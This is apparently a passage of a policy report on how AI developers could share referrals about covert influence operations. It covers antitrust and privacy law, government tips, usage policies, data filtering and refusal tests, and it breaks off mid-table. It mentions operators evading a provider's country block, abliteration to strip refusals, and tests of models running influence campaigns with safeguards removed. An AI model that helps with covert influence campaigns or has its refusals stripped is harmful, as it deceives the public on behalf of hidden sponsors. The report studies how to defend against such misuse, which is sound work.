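In April 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a joint statement to reassure companies that wanted to share information about cyberattacks. They wrote that "properly designed cyber threat information sharing is not likely to raise antitrust concerns" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock*, 2014). The agencies reasoned that such information is highly technical, so it gives competitors little help in coordinating prices or output. They also reaffirmed an earlier advisory letter. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014), that letter accepted an exchange limited to physical and cybersecurity matters, provided that companies did not discuss prices, purchasing or future products.

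The 2014 statement is still in effect. The agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, but the Justice Department said in a footnote that this did not affect the statement. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for public comments on possible new guidelines, and the FTC listed information and data sharing among the subjects that might need them. The 2014 statement describes how the agencies intend to enforce the law, as new guidelines would, so neither would prevent a banned customer from bringing a private lawsuit.

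The agencies had hackers in mind, but much of their reasoning also applies to influence operations. A list of fake news domains is about as technical as a list of servers that distribute malware, and it reveals no more about prices. Their reasoning is weaker for referrals that reveal more about a customer's business, such as what it pays or which products it plans to buy, and doesn't cover an agreement between competitors to ban the customer.

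### Whether providers need a safe harbour

Some experts think that companies exaggerate the antitrust risk. In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, called the case for special antitrust protection "largely hollow", because the antitrust agencies have accepted legitimate cybersecurity sharing for over two decades. It also argued that legal protection had produced little sharing. Participation in the US government's automated system for exchanging cyber threat indicators fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024, to 18 federal and 87 other participants. One private platform supplied 89 per cent of the system's public collection.

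Those figures show that legal protection is not enough to make a government feed useful. They are weak evidence about private exchanges, which could grow while the feed shrinks. But the group's legal argument is convincing for ordinary referrals. OpenAI alerted Anthropic to the Kenyan operator, and Frontier Model Forum members have exchanged jailbreaks, without waiting for Congress to pass an exemption for AI companies.

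Supporters of a safe harbour, a defined set of legally protected activities, point to cases that the 2014 statement doesn't clearly cover. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) argues that the statement deals with IP addresses and threat signatures but not adequately with jailbreaks or poisoned training data. Its safe harbour would still exclude some conduct, including agreements on price or output and exchanges of sensitive business information that the collaboration doesn't need. Nicholas Felstead warned in Lawfare in March 2026 that the mere perception of antitrust risk can deter cautious companies. This is plausible but hard to measure, because a referral that a lawyer stops leaves no public trace.

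In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to reduce this uncertainty, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would give developers an affirmative defence if they were sued for collaborating in good faith solely to address a "covered AI-security risk". According to PRIA, a bill-tracking service, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and the bill would also allow them to coordinate limited delays or restrictions. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work. But Senator Schiff's office justifies the bill mainly by Chinese companies' copying of American models, so it might not protect a provider's referral about fake tweets.

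The bill also got caught up in a larger dispute. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill. AI companies meanwhile asked for a much broader one that would let them slow development together. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called that request "a ruse", and the Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. These critics were objecting to a joint slowdown, which has little in common with sharing a list of fake websites, but anyone who asks Congress to protect referrals will probably meet the same suspicion.

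A coalition could avoid going through Congress by requesting a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it is likely to challenge a proposed arrangement. According to ProMarket, proposals to share business information are among the most common subjects of these requests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about coordinated slowdowns rejected a formal exemption, but many wanted agency guidance, and several mentioned these letters. This looks like the best option for referrals because the department could examine the exact kinds of data the coalition planned to exchange.

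### Protection under the 2015 Act

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers stronger protection than the 2014 statement, but only for some information. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server used in an attack, and "defensive measures", such as a method of blocking one. A company that shares these as the Act requires is protected from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, whether it shares them with the federal government or another company. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the Act exempts shared material from freedom-of-information requests and preserves legal privilege. The Act also overrides other laws that would forbid the sharing, including privacy laws. But companies must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat.

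The Act was in force at the beginning of December 2026, but only until 11 December unless Congress renewed it. It had expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November, then extended it for short periods. The latest extension was part of a stopgap spending measure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed until 2035. The lapses seem to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting, which would matter for a coalition that doesn't exist yet.

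The Act doesn't cover most influence operations, so its expiry date hardly matters for them. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition excludes speech that the First Amendment protects and any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". The Kenyan operator, for example, violated companies' terms but did not break into any system.

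Some operations qualify in part. If operators steal and publish emails, or take over real people's social media accounts, the servers and malware they use are cyber threat indicators. The Iranian operators who got around Anthropic's block on their country are a harder case. Their access was unauthorised, but a lawyer would still have to explain how writing propaganda harmed Claude's security or data. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he would like Congress to add terms for problems such as distillation attacks. That update wouldn't necessarily help with propaganda.

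A provider can lawfully share information that the Act doesn't cover, but it has to defend itself under ordinary law if a customer sues over it. A wrongly accused advertising agency, for example, might claim defamation or interference with its business. The provider would reduce that risk by labelling guesses as guesses and telling only people who need to know.

ANCHOR-CI, a council run by the US Department of Homeland Security, leaves the same gap. It replaces a council that the department abolished in March 2025, where the government held discussions with companies that run critical infrastructure. A department can give companies a private place to talk to officials, but only Congress can make them immune from private lawsuits. A participant may be able to rely on the 2015 Act when it describes a hacking campaign, but probably not when it describes a network of fake newsrooms.

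### What privacy law lets a provider pass on

US law treats what a user writes differently from information about the user. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits companies that carry, store or process communications for the public from disclosing their contents. The same companies can give other records, such as a subscriber's name or phone number, to anyone except a government body. A government body usually needs legal process, such as a warrant or subpoena, unless an exception applies, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life. A provider may therefore be free to give a user's phone number to a competitor but not to the FBI.

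It is uncertain how well this law fits chatbots, because Congress wrote it for email and remote computing. A provider might argue that it is the intended recipient of a prompt and can therefore disclose it, or that users consented by accepting terms that mention sharing for safety purposes. The Act has an exception for a provider protecting its own rights or property, but protecting a competitor's service is a different purpose. A cautious lawyer will treat prompts as protected contents. The provider also has to keep the promises in its privacy policy, since the FTC can treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice.

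The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including an email address or IP address, and requires a legal basis for each use. The most likely basis for a referral is "legitimate interests". The provider must have a genuine reason to share the data, need that data for the purpose, and show that the person's rights don't outweigh the reason. The GDPR lists fraud prevention and network security as examples of legitimate interests. It doesn't list exposing covert influence operations, although the deception involved makes them similar to fraud.

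Political opinions get extra protection under the GDPR, and a legitimate interest alone isn't enough to share them. This may not prevent referrals about propaganda, because an operator's output can reveal little about the operator's own views. LKM, the French advertising agency, sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants. The greater risk is in sharing other people's data, such as the messages that the MEK-aligned network used to profile people in Iran.

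The GDPR also imposes duties after a referral. The recipient must normally tell the person within a month that it has their data, unless doing so would seriously undermine the investigation. If the sender later corrects or deletes the data, it must generally inform every recipient. Sending the data from Europe to the United States requires a recognised safeguard, such as standard contract terms. Providers can settle most of this in advance by signing one agreement that covers all their referrals.

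### Sorting the contents of one referral

Suppose Anthropic wanted to refer LKM to another closed provider. LKM's staff were presumably in France, so the GDPR would apply to their personal data even though Anthropic is American. It would not cover the company's name, because it protects only people.

| Item | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The fake sites' domains and the identifier of their shared deployment | Send freely | They identify websites, and anyone can check the domains |
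| Times at which the sites published matching articles | Send freely | LKM made the articles public |
| Fake accounts on X | Send freely, after checking that none belongs to a real person | An invented person has no privacy, but a hijacked account has a real owner |
| Staff email addresses, phone numbers, payment details and IP addresses | Send with a legal basis | They are personal data, but may be the only way to find matching accounts |
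| Instructions that staff gave to Claude | Send short extracts with a legal basis, after removing names | They are contents of communications under US law and may be personal data under EU law |
| Pasted documents about journalists, voters or other third parties | Keep back | The recipient doesn't need them to find LKM |
| What LKM paid Anthropic, and which products it planned to buy | Keep back | This is commercial information about a customer |
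| A request that the recipient also ban LKM | Keep back | It could turn an exchange of evidence into an agreement |

The items that a provider can send freely would be enough for a useful search. The recipient could search its own logs for the domains and ask for account details only if it found something. A provider with no trace of LKM would then never receive a French employee's phone number. This two-step method is slower than sending everything at once, which could matter when an operator is about to move.

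### Governments as partners

Until 2025, US agencies regularly exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reported that the Trump administration then cut the offices that did this work at the FBI, the State Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed a similar office at the State Department in April. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced plans to shrink the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had combined intelligence on foreign influence.

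No US office appears to have taken over this regular exchange. The FBI can still investigate crimes such as hacking that are connected with an operation, and prosecutors can demand records from a provider. The White House's newer AI bodies deal with attacks on computers and infrastructure. Providers may find it easier to work with a foreign agency such as France's VIGINUM.

The administration justified the cuts partly on free-speech grounds. Rubio accused the State Department office of working to silence and censor Americans. The objection is that a company may feel unable to ignore a suggestion from an agency that can investigate or regulate it. Officials could then use the company to remove lawful speech that the Constitution would prevent them from removing themselves. Efforts to counter influence operations are a likely place for this to happen, because officials can mislabel a real citizen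 as a foreign persona, either by mistake or because it suits them.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users argued that federal officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing to seek an injunction because they had not shown a sufficient link between the officials' actions and their own injuries. Platforms had started restricting some of this content before the officials contacted them and often used their own judgement. The three dissenting justices thought that at least one user had standing and that the White House had probably coerced Facebook. The majority did not decide whether the officials' contacts with platforms were lawful, so the ruling doesn't give officials general permission to request removals. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the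 Court had unanimously held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into punishing speech.

The objection has also delayed a long-term renewal of the 2015 Act. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has refused to allow one unless Congress adds a provision to stop the government from pressuring social media companies over speech. The Act protects exchanges about hacking, which almost never involve anyone's political opinions. A coalition that mixed propaganda referrals with cybersecurity data could make the Act even harder to renew.

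The security argument is that governments can see and do things companies can't. In July 2024 the US Justice Department seized two domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian operation that had used AI software to create fake Americans. X then suspended the remaining accounts. Intelligence agencies may also be able to observe operators who run models on their own machines. Axios described leaked documents in which GoLaxy, a Chinese company, appeared to use DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model to build realistic personas. They also included profiles of at least 117 members of Congress. GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents. Without a leak, probably only an intelligence agency could have learned of them.

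That is a strong argument for letting governments send information to providers. The argument for providers sending users' data to governments is weaker, partly because a government may be behind the operation being reported. The Kenyan tweets praised a minister, and Anthropic linked another operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates. A provider that reported either case to the government concerned might have alerted the people who commissioned the operation.

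A coalition could answer much of the free-speech objection to accepting government tips by setting conditions on them. The agency would put each tip in writing, give its evidence that a foreign state was involved, and not ask for any account or post to be removed. The provider would then investigate under its own rules. Publishing the number of tips received and the share that led to a ban would let outsiders see whether providers were exercising their own judgement. A provider that acted on every tip would have difficulty proving that it was making its own decisions.

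## Writing a standard that closed and open-weight developers can both meet

Providers that investigate tips under different rules will reach different decisions. A shared standard, in which several developers accept the same duties against misuse, would reduce this disagreement. Its drafters have to define an offence that often looks like ordinary politics. They also have to find duties for developers who cannot see most use of a model once they publish its weights.

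### Defining the offence

In June 2026 OpenAI described a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, used to write comments claiming that data centres were raising electricity prices for average families. Many Americans make the same complaint under their own names, and they may well be right. Neither a reader nor the model that wrote the covert comments could tell them from honest ones by their wording. OpenAI objected because the operators had joined an American debate "while hiding who they were and what motivated them".

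A standard therefore has to require both deception and coordination, rather than define the offence by topic, slant or accuracy. Deception or coordination alone is common and often harmless. A dissident who blogs under a false name deceives readers about who is writing, but is only one person with an opinion. A trade union that gives 5,000 members the same letter to send is coordinating them, but they sign their own names.

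The exact wording of a standard determines which cases it covers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) defines influence operations as organised attempts to sway opinion or political results through "fake personas, fabricated content, or deceptive amplification". That definition fits the Kenyan tweets well but Radio Lengo Songo less well, because the station, in the Central African Republic, and its listeners are real. The two people who delivered ghost-written testimony at the UN Human Rights Council were also real. In both the radio and testimony cases, the audience didn't know who was directing the message.

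A definition based on hidden direction would cover these cases, but it could also cover much public relations work, such as speeches written for politicians and opinion articles that companies write for their executives. The standard could exclude ghost-writing when the audience knows whose interests the speaker represents. It would still cover front groups that hide their funders, including domestic ones, and some of those groups' clients will be customers that AI companies would rather keep.

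Even a good definition is hard for a model to apply to a single request. Users in a second group of accounts asked ChatGPT for comments and images criticising US tariffs, and told it to leave out China's leader Xi Jinping and include only President Trump. An American cartoonist might give the same instruction. The instruction becomes suspicious when many linked accounts behind VPNs give it, but the model can't detect that pattern from one conversation.

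The standard should therefore require the model to refuse when the request itself reveals the deception, for example by asking for 30 comments from invented voters to post as real ones. It should require the provider to look for other deception in patterns across sessions and accounts. Nobody can monitor those patterns when an operator runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

### What developers' rules prohibit now

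OpenAI has the broadest ban. Its November 2025 *Usage policies* prohibit deceit, spam and impersonation, and also political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, so the ban covers honest campaigns too.

Anthropic, by contrast, narrowed its ban on campaigning and lobbying in a policy that took effect on 15 September 2025. The ban now covers only uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters (Anthropic, 2025). In its election tests, Anthropic now counts creating campaign content as a legitimate request that Claude should fulfil.

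A mayoral candidate who openly uses a model to write 2,000 adverts breaks OpenAI's rules but probably not Anthropic's, unless the campaign also uses Claude to target voters. If OpenAI referred the account as "banned for political campaigning", Anthropic would not know whether the user had broken Anthropic's rules. A referral should include what the user concealed, if anything, as well as which rule the user broke.

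An advantage of OpenAI's approach is that an investigator can often recognise mass campaign messages from their content, without having to prove who is behind them. But small parties, which can least afford professional writers, lose a legal use of the technology. The campaigning rule also doesn't cover the comments about data centres, because they didn't concern a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI has to rely on its rules against deception for those.

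Google's generative AI policy, revised in December 2024, has no general ban on campaigning. It prohibits impersonation intended to deceive, misleading claims about democratic processes, and passing off AI-generated content as solely human work in order to deceive. These rules would cover many fake personas, but they apply less clearly to a network that posts true claims from accounts with no visible connection to one another.

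Meta's policy for Llama forbids users from creating disinformation, presenting the model's output as human-made, or generating false online engagement. If the CopyCop network runs an altered version of Llama, as Recorded Future thinks is very likely, it probably breaks all three rules every day, and Meta has no log that would show it.

Chinese developers often release open-weight models with fewer rules, or none. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released Qwen3 that April under Apache 2.0. Neither licence restricts what people use the model for. Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, but the conditions that TechInformed describes are commercial. Large businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain user or revenue thresholds must carry its branding. These conditions would be unlikely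 to apply to an influence operation.

| Rules | Do they prohibit covert influence? | Do they prohibit open campaigning? | Where can the developer see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies | Yes, as deception or election interference | Yes, at scale | On its own services |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Yes, as deceptive campaigning or fake content | No, apart from limits such as those on voter targeting | On its own services |
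| Google's policy for generative AI | In part, through rules on impersonation and misleading claims | No general ban | On its own services |
| Meta's policy for Llama | Yes, through rules on disinformation and fake engagement | No general ban | Only where Meta runs the model |
| Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 | Main conditions are commercial | Main conditions are commercial | In its own apps and API |
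| Licences for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 | No | No | Only where the developer runs the model |

Persuading all these companies to adopt the same sentence about influence operations would take fairly little effort, and it would make referrals easier to understand. But a shared rule would do little about operators who run their own models. Meta already has one of the most relevant rules in the table but almost no way to tell when someone breaks it.

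### Which duties survive release

Some duties that a standard could impose concern how a developer builds a model, and any developer can carry those out. Others depend on seeing what users do, so only the company running the model can carry them out.

| Duty | Closed provider | Open-weight developer | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse | Yes, and can retrain it later | Yes, before release | Weakens: users can remove the refusals |
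| Test the model before release | Yes | Yes, including a version without refusals | Ends as a safeguard, though outsiders can repeat the tests |
| Filter the training data | Yes | Yes | Lasts longest, though further training can restore some knowledge |
| Monitor accounts | Yes | Only on a service it runs itself | **Disappears** for copies that others run |
| Report operations | Yes | Only those it sees on its own service or learns of from others | **Mostly disappears**; hosts may still see some |
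| Release in stages | Yes, and can reverse a stage | Yes, by offering a hosted version first | **Disappears**: nobody can recall the copies |
| Document risks and safeguards for hosts | Useful for companies that resell access | Yes | Survives, but a host can ignore it |

The duties that disappear are the ones that have worked best against influence operations. Every public provider case began when someone noticed an account or received a tip about one. Refusals stopped a few blatant requests, such as the plan to discredit Takaichi, but most operators got most of what they asked for until an investigator found them.

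Reporting is also the duty that most directly benefits other companies. Anthropic already says it has a responsibility to disclose misuse, and hopes its reports will help other developers recognise similar patterns. A standard could make disclosure a duty with a deadline, so that a company couldn't wait nine months to publish a case its competitors needed to know about. The deadline would apply to private referrals first, since publishing too early can warn an operator.

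Staged release briefly lets an open-weight developer monitor and control the use of its model as a closed provider does. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. During those 12 days, it could watch how people used the model and still decide to withhold the weights. That might be long enough to find a new jailbreak, but it's very short for detecting an influence operation, since an operator may spend longer than that preparing fake accounts. A standard that relied on staged release would have to specify a longer period and require the developer to look for influence operations during it.

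A developer can easily document for hosts which requests it trained the model to refuse, how the model performed in tests, and which misuse the refusals are unlikely to stop. Without this information, a host might assume the model will refuse to write propaganda and see no need to monitor its customers.

### Why filtering suits hacking better than persuasion

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so anyone who removes the refusals can use it. A developer who filters the training data tries to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data and training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted learning the subject through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens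 (fragments of words) of relevant text, and the filter didn't noticeably harm unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt.

Moonshot used filtering on a much larger commercial model. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model became better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew, although nobody had deliberately trained it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The company removed both but kept general coding tasks.

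Moonshot then tested the effect of the cuts, using recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. A version of the model trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 per cent. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the previous version, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 per cent. The new model's improvements therefore raised the success rate by several times as much as filtering lowered it.

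Moonshot also tested DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7 per cent. A hacker who switched to it from the filtered Kimi model would regain about half of the capability the filter removed. This is another case where one good model outside the scheme weakens it, even in a field where filtering works.

Moonshot's stated goal was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This standard allows a dangerous open-weight model as long as another available model is more dangerous, so the limit rises whenever closed models improve. If applied to propaganda, it would restrict very little, because closed models already write persuasive posts.

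The filter doesn't seem to have made the model uncompetitive. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents. According to Constantin, that put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 58.2 per cent, and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 66.4 per cent. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to make filtering a standard duty for hacking or biology.

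Persuasion is a much worse target for removal from training data than knowledge of how to exploit a particular kind of software flaw, which is found in a limited set of manuals, reports and code. Persuasive writing appears in speeches, adverts, sermons, court judgments, product reviews and arguments between strangers online. A model trained without any of it couldn't draft a cover letter. An influence operation also needs translation, summarising and ordinary coding, which the developer wants the model to do well.

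A filter would also be easy to get around. The operation linked to Emirati officials loaded its own "doctrine file" into hundreds of sessions, so the model didn't need to have learned the political line in training. An operator could probably restore lost persuasiveness by fine-tuning the model on public examples, much as Hackenburg and colleagues made a raw model persuasive.

Developers could try a narrower filter that targets guides to making fake accounts look genuine. Even this filter could also catch legitimate material, because companies test their own websites with code that logs in and clicks through pages. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a filter. It may be worth testing, but a standard shouldn't require it until someone has shown that it works.

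### Testing whether a developer complies

Anthropic has published the most useful tests of how a model responds to influence operations. The simplest used 600 prompts about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 per cent of the time. Including both kinds of prompt is worth copying, because a model that refused everything would score only 50 per cent.

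A second test simulated longer conversations in which someone pursued an influence operation step by step. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 94 per cent. These lower scores are probably a better guide to real use, since the operators in Anthropic's own cases seldom asked for everything at once. Anthropic says that monitoring and standing instructions to the model reduce the risk further once the model is in use.

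An operator can also try again. If each conversation were independent, someone would have a better than even chance of getting at least one inappropriate response from Sonnet 4.6 within seven conversations, and from Opus 4.7 within twelve. Real attempts aren't independent, and a response that counts as inappropriate may not be useful to the operator. Even so, a model that scores 94 per cent protects much better against misuse when accounts are monitored, because a closed provider can notice failed attempts that nobody would see on a private machine.

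The third test measured whether a model could run an influence operation by itself, from planning to execution. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a digest of the evaluation for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two scenarios, each with 70 success criteria. The finished model refused from the start in both and completed almost nothing. Anthropic also ran versions without the safeguards to measure what the models could do, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. Mythos Preview still needed a person to direct most operational steps, and it was poor at managing networks of personas and coordinating content delivery.

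A standard should require every developer to publish results for its model both with and without safeguards. The result with safeguards would show whether a closed provider's training works. The result without them would show what an operator could get from a downloaded copy, and it matters more for an open-weight model because users can remove the refusals. Without this requirement, an open-weight developer could report a high refusal rate that would no longer hold once someone altered the model.

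No developer of a leading open-weight model appears to have published an equivalent test, and outside evaluators have concentrated on other subjects. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on the skills needed to exploit software. It scored 32 per cent, beating the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2. CAISI also compared the older Kimi K2 Thinking with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on a "CCP alignment score", which measures how closely a model's answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. This score does not measure whether a model would write 500 fake comments for anyone who asked.

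The closest published result is Olejnik's finding that small models never refused to play political personas. It isn't comparable with Anthropic's scores because Olejnik asked the models to argue in character, and many of those requests would be legitimate in a debating exercise. Claude might have agreed to them as well.

Open weights make the missing comparison easy to run. Anyone with enough computing power can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it with or without its refusals, whereas only Anthropic can switch off Claude's safeguards. Evaluators mainly lack a common set of scenarios. Anthropic could share its own privately with CAISI or a similar institute, without revealing to operators what behaviour it looks for.

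All these tests examine the model rather than the company. To test account monitoring, an auditor could run a mock operation on a provider's service with the provider's consent, using several accounts and publishing nothing. The detection staff shouldn't know when the exercise is taking place. The auditor would record how long they took to find the first account and whether they then found the others. A provider that never notices the mock operation would be failing at monitoring, which is a more important duty than refusing harmful requests, even if it scores 99 per cent on refusals.

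### Four voluntary agreements

Companies have already signed several voluntary agreements on AI safety, and a coalition might hope to extend one instead of writing a new one. Of these, the Munich accord, which 20 technology companies signed in February 2024, came closest to addressing influence operations. It covered realistic AI-generated audio, images and video that deceptively imitated candidates or election officials, or that gave voters false information about how to vote. The signatories promised to develop tools to detect such content and to share what they learned.

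That definition excluded text, so the accord did not cover the fake comments and articles that make up most of what language models produce for influence operations. It also applied only to elections in 2024. Several signatories published progress updates, but each chose what to report, and nobody was responsible for checking them. None of the three later agreements covered the same subject.

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments before a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The commitments deal with severe risks from the most capable models. The companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to release a model if they couldn't keep it within those limits. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, but some missed that deadline without any penalty. The commitments don't name influence operations,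 and propaganda would rarely be serious enough to count as a severe risk.

In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

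The outside auditor is the most useful part of the accord for a coalition. An auditor already checking a company's monitoring could also check its work on influence operations, if the companies' standards mentioned them. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could add influence operations at those meetings.

The Paris Call of November 2026 is broader and looser. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, which focuses on loss of control over AI and on "dangerous misuse", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Influence operations could arguably count as dangerous misuse, but the text doesn't name them. Its section on sharing information also focuses on cyber incidents and failures to control AI, and includes only a promise to explore "whether a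 cooperation mechanism would help".

The Paris Call addresses open-weight models directly. Developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards, including by "abliteration", a method of removing a model's refusals. They also acknowledge the importance of addressing this risk without losing the benefits of open development, but they don't promise any specific action. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agreement has no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak.

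The list of signatories was still changing after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies and said that others could join. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, had nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies; it omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch version also added "verification" to a list of urgent aims, though neither version specifies who would verify what.

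| Agreement | Names influence operations? | Signatories that publish weights | Deadline | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, February 2024 | No, but covers deceptive election audio, images and video | Meta, Stability AI and others | Applied to elections in 2024 | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | No | Meta, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and others | Safety frameworks by February 2025 | Optional |
| White House, September 2026 | No | Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | None in the accord itself | An independent auditor or evaluator |
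| Paris, November 2026 | No | Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, OpenAI and others | None | "Where appropriate" |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed all four agreements. They are also the only two companies known to have exchanged a referral about an influence operation, so the agreements' strongest supporters are the companies whose practices a new standard would change least. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Hugging Face, which did, matters because it stores a large share of the open-weight models that people download.

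Chinese model developers appear only on the Seoul list. Zhipu AI was among the first signatories, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot signed none of the four, but Moonshot filtered its training data and published the result, which is more than most signatories have done for their open-weight models. Whether a company has signed is evidently a poor guide to what it does, and a coalition might get further by asking Moonshot to repeat and publish a specific test than by asking it to sign another declaration.

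### Identical duties or fitted ones

One argument for identical duties is that operators look for the developer that asks the least of them. If open-weight developers have fewer duties, their models become the obvious choice. Identical duties would also be fairer to competitors. Account monitoring requires investigators, software and lawyers, and a company shouldn't be able to avoid those costs by publishing its weights. Outsiders could also compare compliance more easily.

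Nobody can monitor every copy of a published model, so a literal duty to monitor all use would ban open-weight models. Drafters who want open-weight developers to sign will soften the duty until everyone can meet it. In the Paris Call, for example, developers promise to be able to shut down model operations "within their control". That is a real commitment for Claude, but it requires almost nothing of a developer whose model thousands of people have downloaded. A standard made entirely of such phrases would treat all developers equally but omit most of the measures that catch influence operations.

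A standard can fit each company's duties to what it can actually do. The Paris Call endorses this principle when it assigns responsibility to companies "based on their role". Under this approach, an open-weight developer would do more before release to make up for doing less afterwards. This is reasonable for hacking or biology, where filtering and careful tests can reduce the knowledge a downloaded model contains. It works badly for propaganda. If a test shows that a new model writes convincing fake comments, the developer has no effective filter to apply, and withholding the model would achieve little when other models can already write them.

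The best compromise is probably to attach duties to services instead of companies. Whoever runs a model for customers would monitor those customers, investigate referrals and report influence operations, even if the weights are also public. Moonshot would have these duties for its apps and API, DeepSeek for its chat service and OpenAI for ChatGPT, and hosts would have their own version. Every developer would also use the same definition of an influence operation, train its models to refuse openly deceptive requests, and publish test results with and without safeguards.

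This arrangement would still not cover operators who run models on their own machines, and a standard should state that limit. A usage policy that nobody can enforce may lead hosts and governments to believe that someone is monitoring these operators. Test results for a model with its refusals removed would be more useful, because social media platforms would learn from them what kind of fake accounts to expect from people who have downloaded it.

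## Getting developers to comply

A developer that accepts a shared standard must immediately pay for investigators and software, and it will lose some honest customers whose requests it refuses or whose accounts it wrongly bans. The main benefit is a reduction in influence operations, which also helps competitors that spend nothing. If one competitor with a good enough model stays out, the people running these operations can switch to that model, and the reduction may never happen.

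### A payoff example

Suppose two closed providers, A and B, have equally good models, and each must decide whether to restrict misuse. Restricting lowers a provider's payoff by 2 units. If only one restricts, it loses another 2 units as customers move to the other provider, and the operators move too. If both restrict, operators have no easy alternative, and each provider gains 3 units from fewer scandals and less pressure for regulation.

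| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
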